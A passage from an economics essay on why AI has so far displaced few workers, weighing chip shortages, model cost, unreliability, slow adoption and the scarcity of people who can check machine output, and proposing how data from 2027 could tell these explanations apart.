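Usage limits are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that subscribers have quotas. But unlimited use for a fixed monthly fee would attract a few extremely heavy users, so a seller needs quotas even when it has spare chips. Tighter quotas for the same fee would be a clearer sign of a chip shortage. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, but a company might offer this with or without a shortage, because some customers will pay for speed.

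Cost keeps the best models out of some work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. Computing power limits the automation of those tasks, as in Restrepo's compute-limited transition. The limit is weaker where a cheaper model is good enough, and Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

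AI companies struggled to buy enough chips throughout 2026, whereas chips would have stood idle if slow adoption were the only obstacle. Adoption could still be slow in the offices where most exposed people work. Programmers and AI laboratories could use up the supply by writing code that nobody would otherwise have written and training new models, while most insurers and law firms had barely begun to reorganise.

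Computing power seems to limit the most expensive agents, but it seems to explain little of the steady employment across exposed occupations, since prices fell. Unreliable machines and slow adoption explain more. Epoch AI's staff still had to correct work from the best models available. Rising demand helps explain why programmers kept their jobs as AI wrote more of the code, and it may partly explain why Philippine call centers grew. Hiring fell without a rise in dismissals, as a time lag would predict, but the same would happen if employers needed fewer beginners.

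### Checking the work of machines

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarcest input will be people who can check what machines produce. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. They suggest that early AI products did well in chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge these in seconds.

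If they are right, the decline in hiring of young people could create a bottleneck later. Experienced people learned to spot mistakes by doing routine work themselves. A law firm that stops hiring juniors because AI drafts its contracts will have fewer lawyers in ten years who can tell a good contract from a bad one. Those who remain could become more valuable. This argument is theoretical and assumes that machines won't learn to check each other's work reliably in the meantime. The AI judge's failure on freelance projects supports that assumption for now.

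### The months after June 2026

The payroll records end before the largest improvement in AI agents. In June 2026, the best published agents still failed at least five out of six freelance projects. Fable 5.2, which fails fewer than three in five, came out in November. Comparing its score with June employment makes the gap between technological progress and worker displacement look wider than it was at any one time.

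This timing offers a way to tell whether employers have held back because agents are unreliable or because adoption is slow. If the main reason was that agents made too many mistakes, hiring for exposed jobs should weaken further within a few quarters of the better models, and experienced workers might begin to lose jobs too. If employers mainly need years to reorganise, 2027 should look much like 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* continues the payroll series. A recession after the fall in AI shares could also reduce hiring, which would make the two explanations harder to tell apart.
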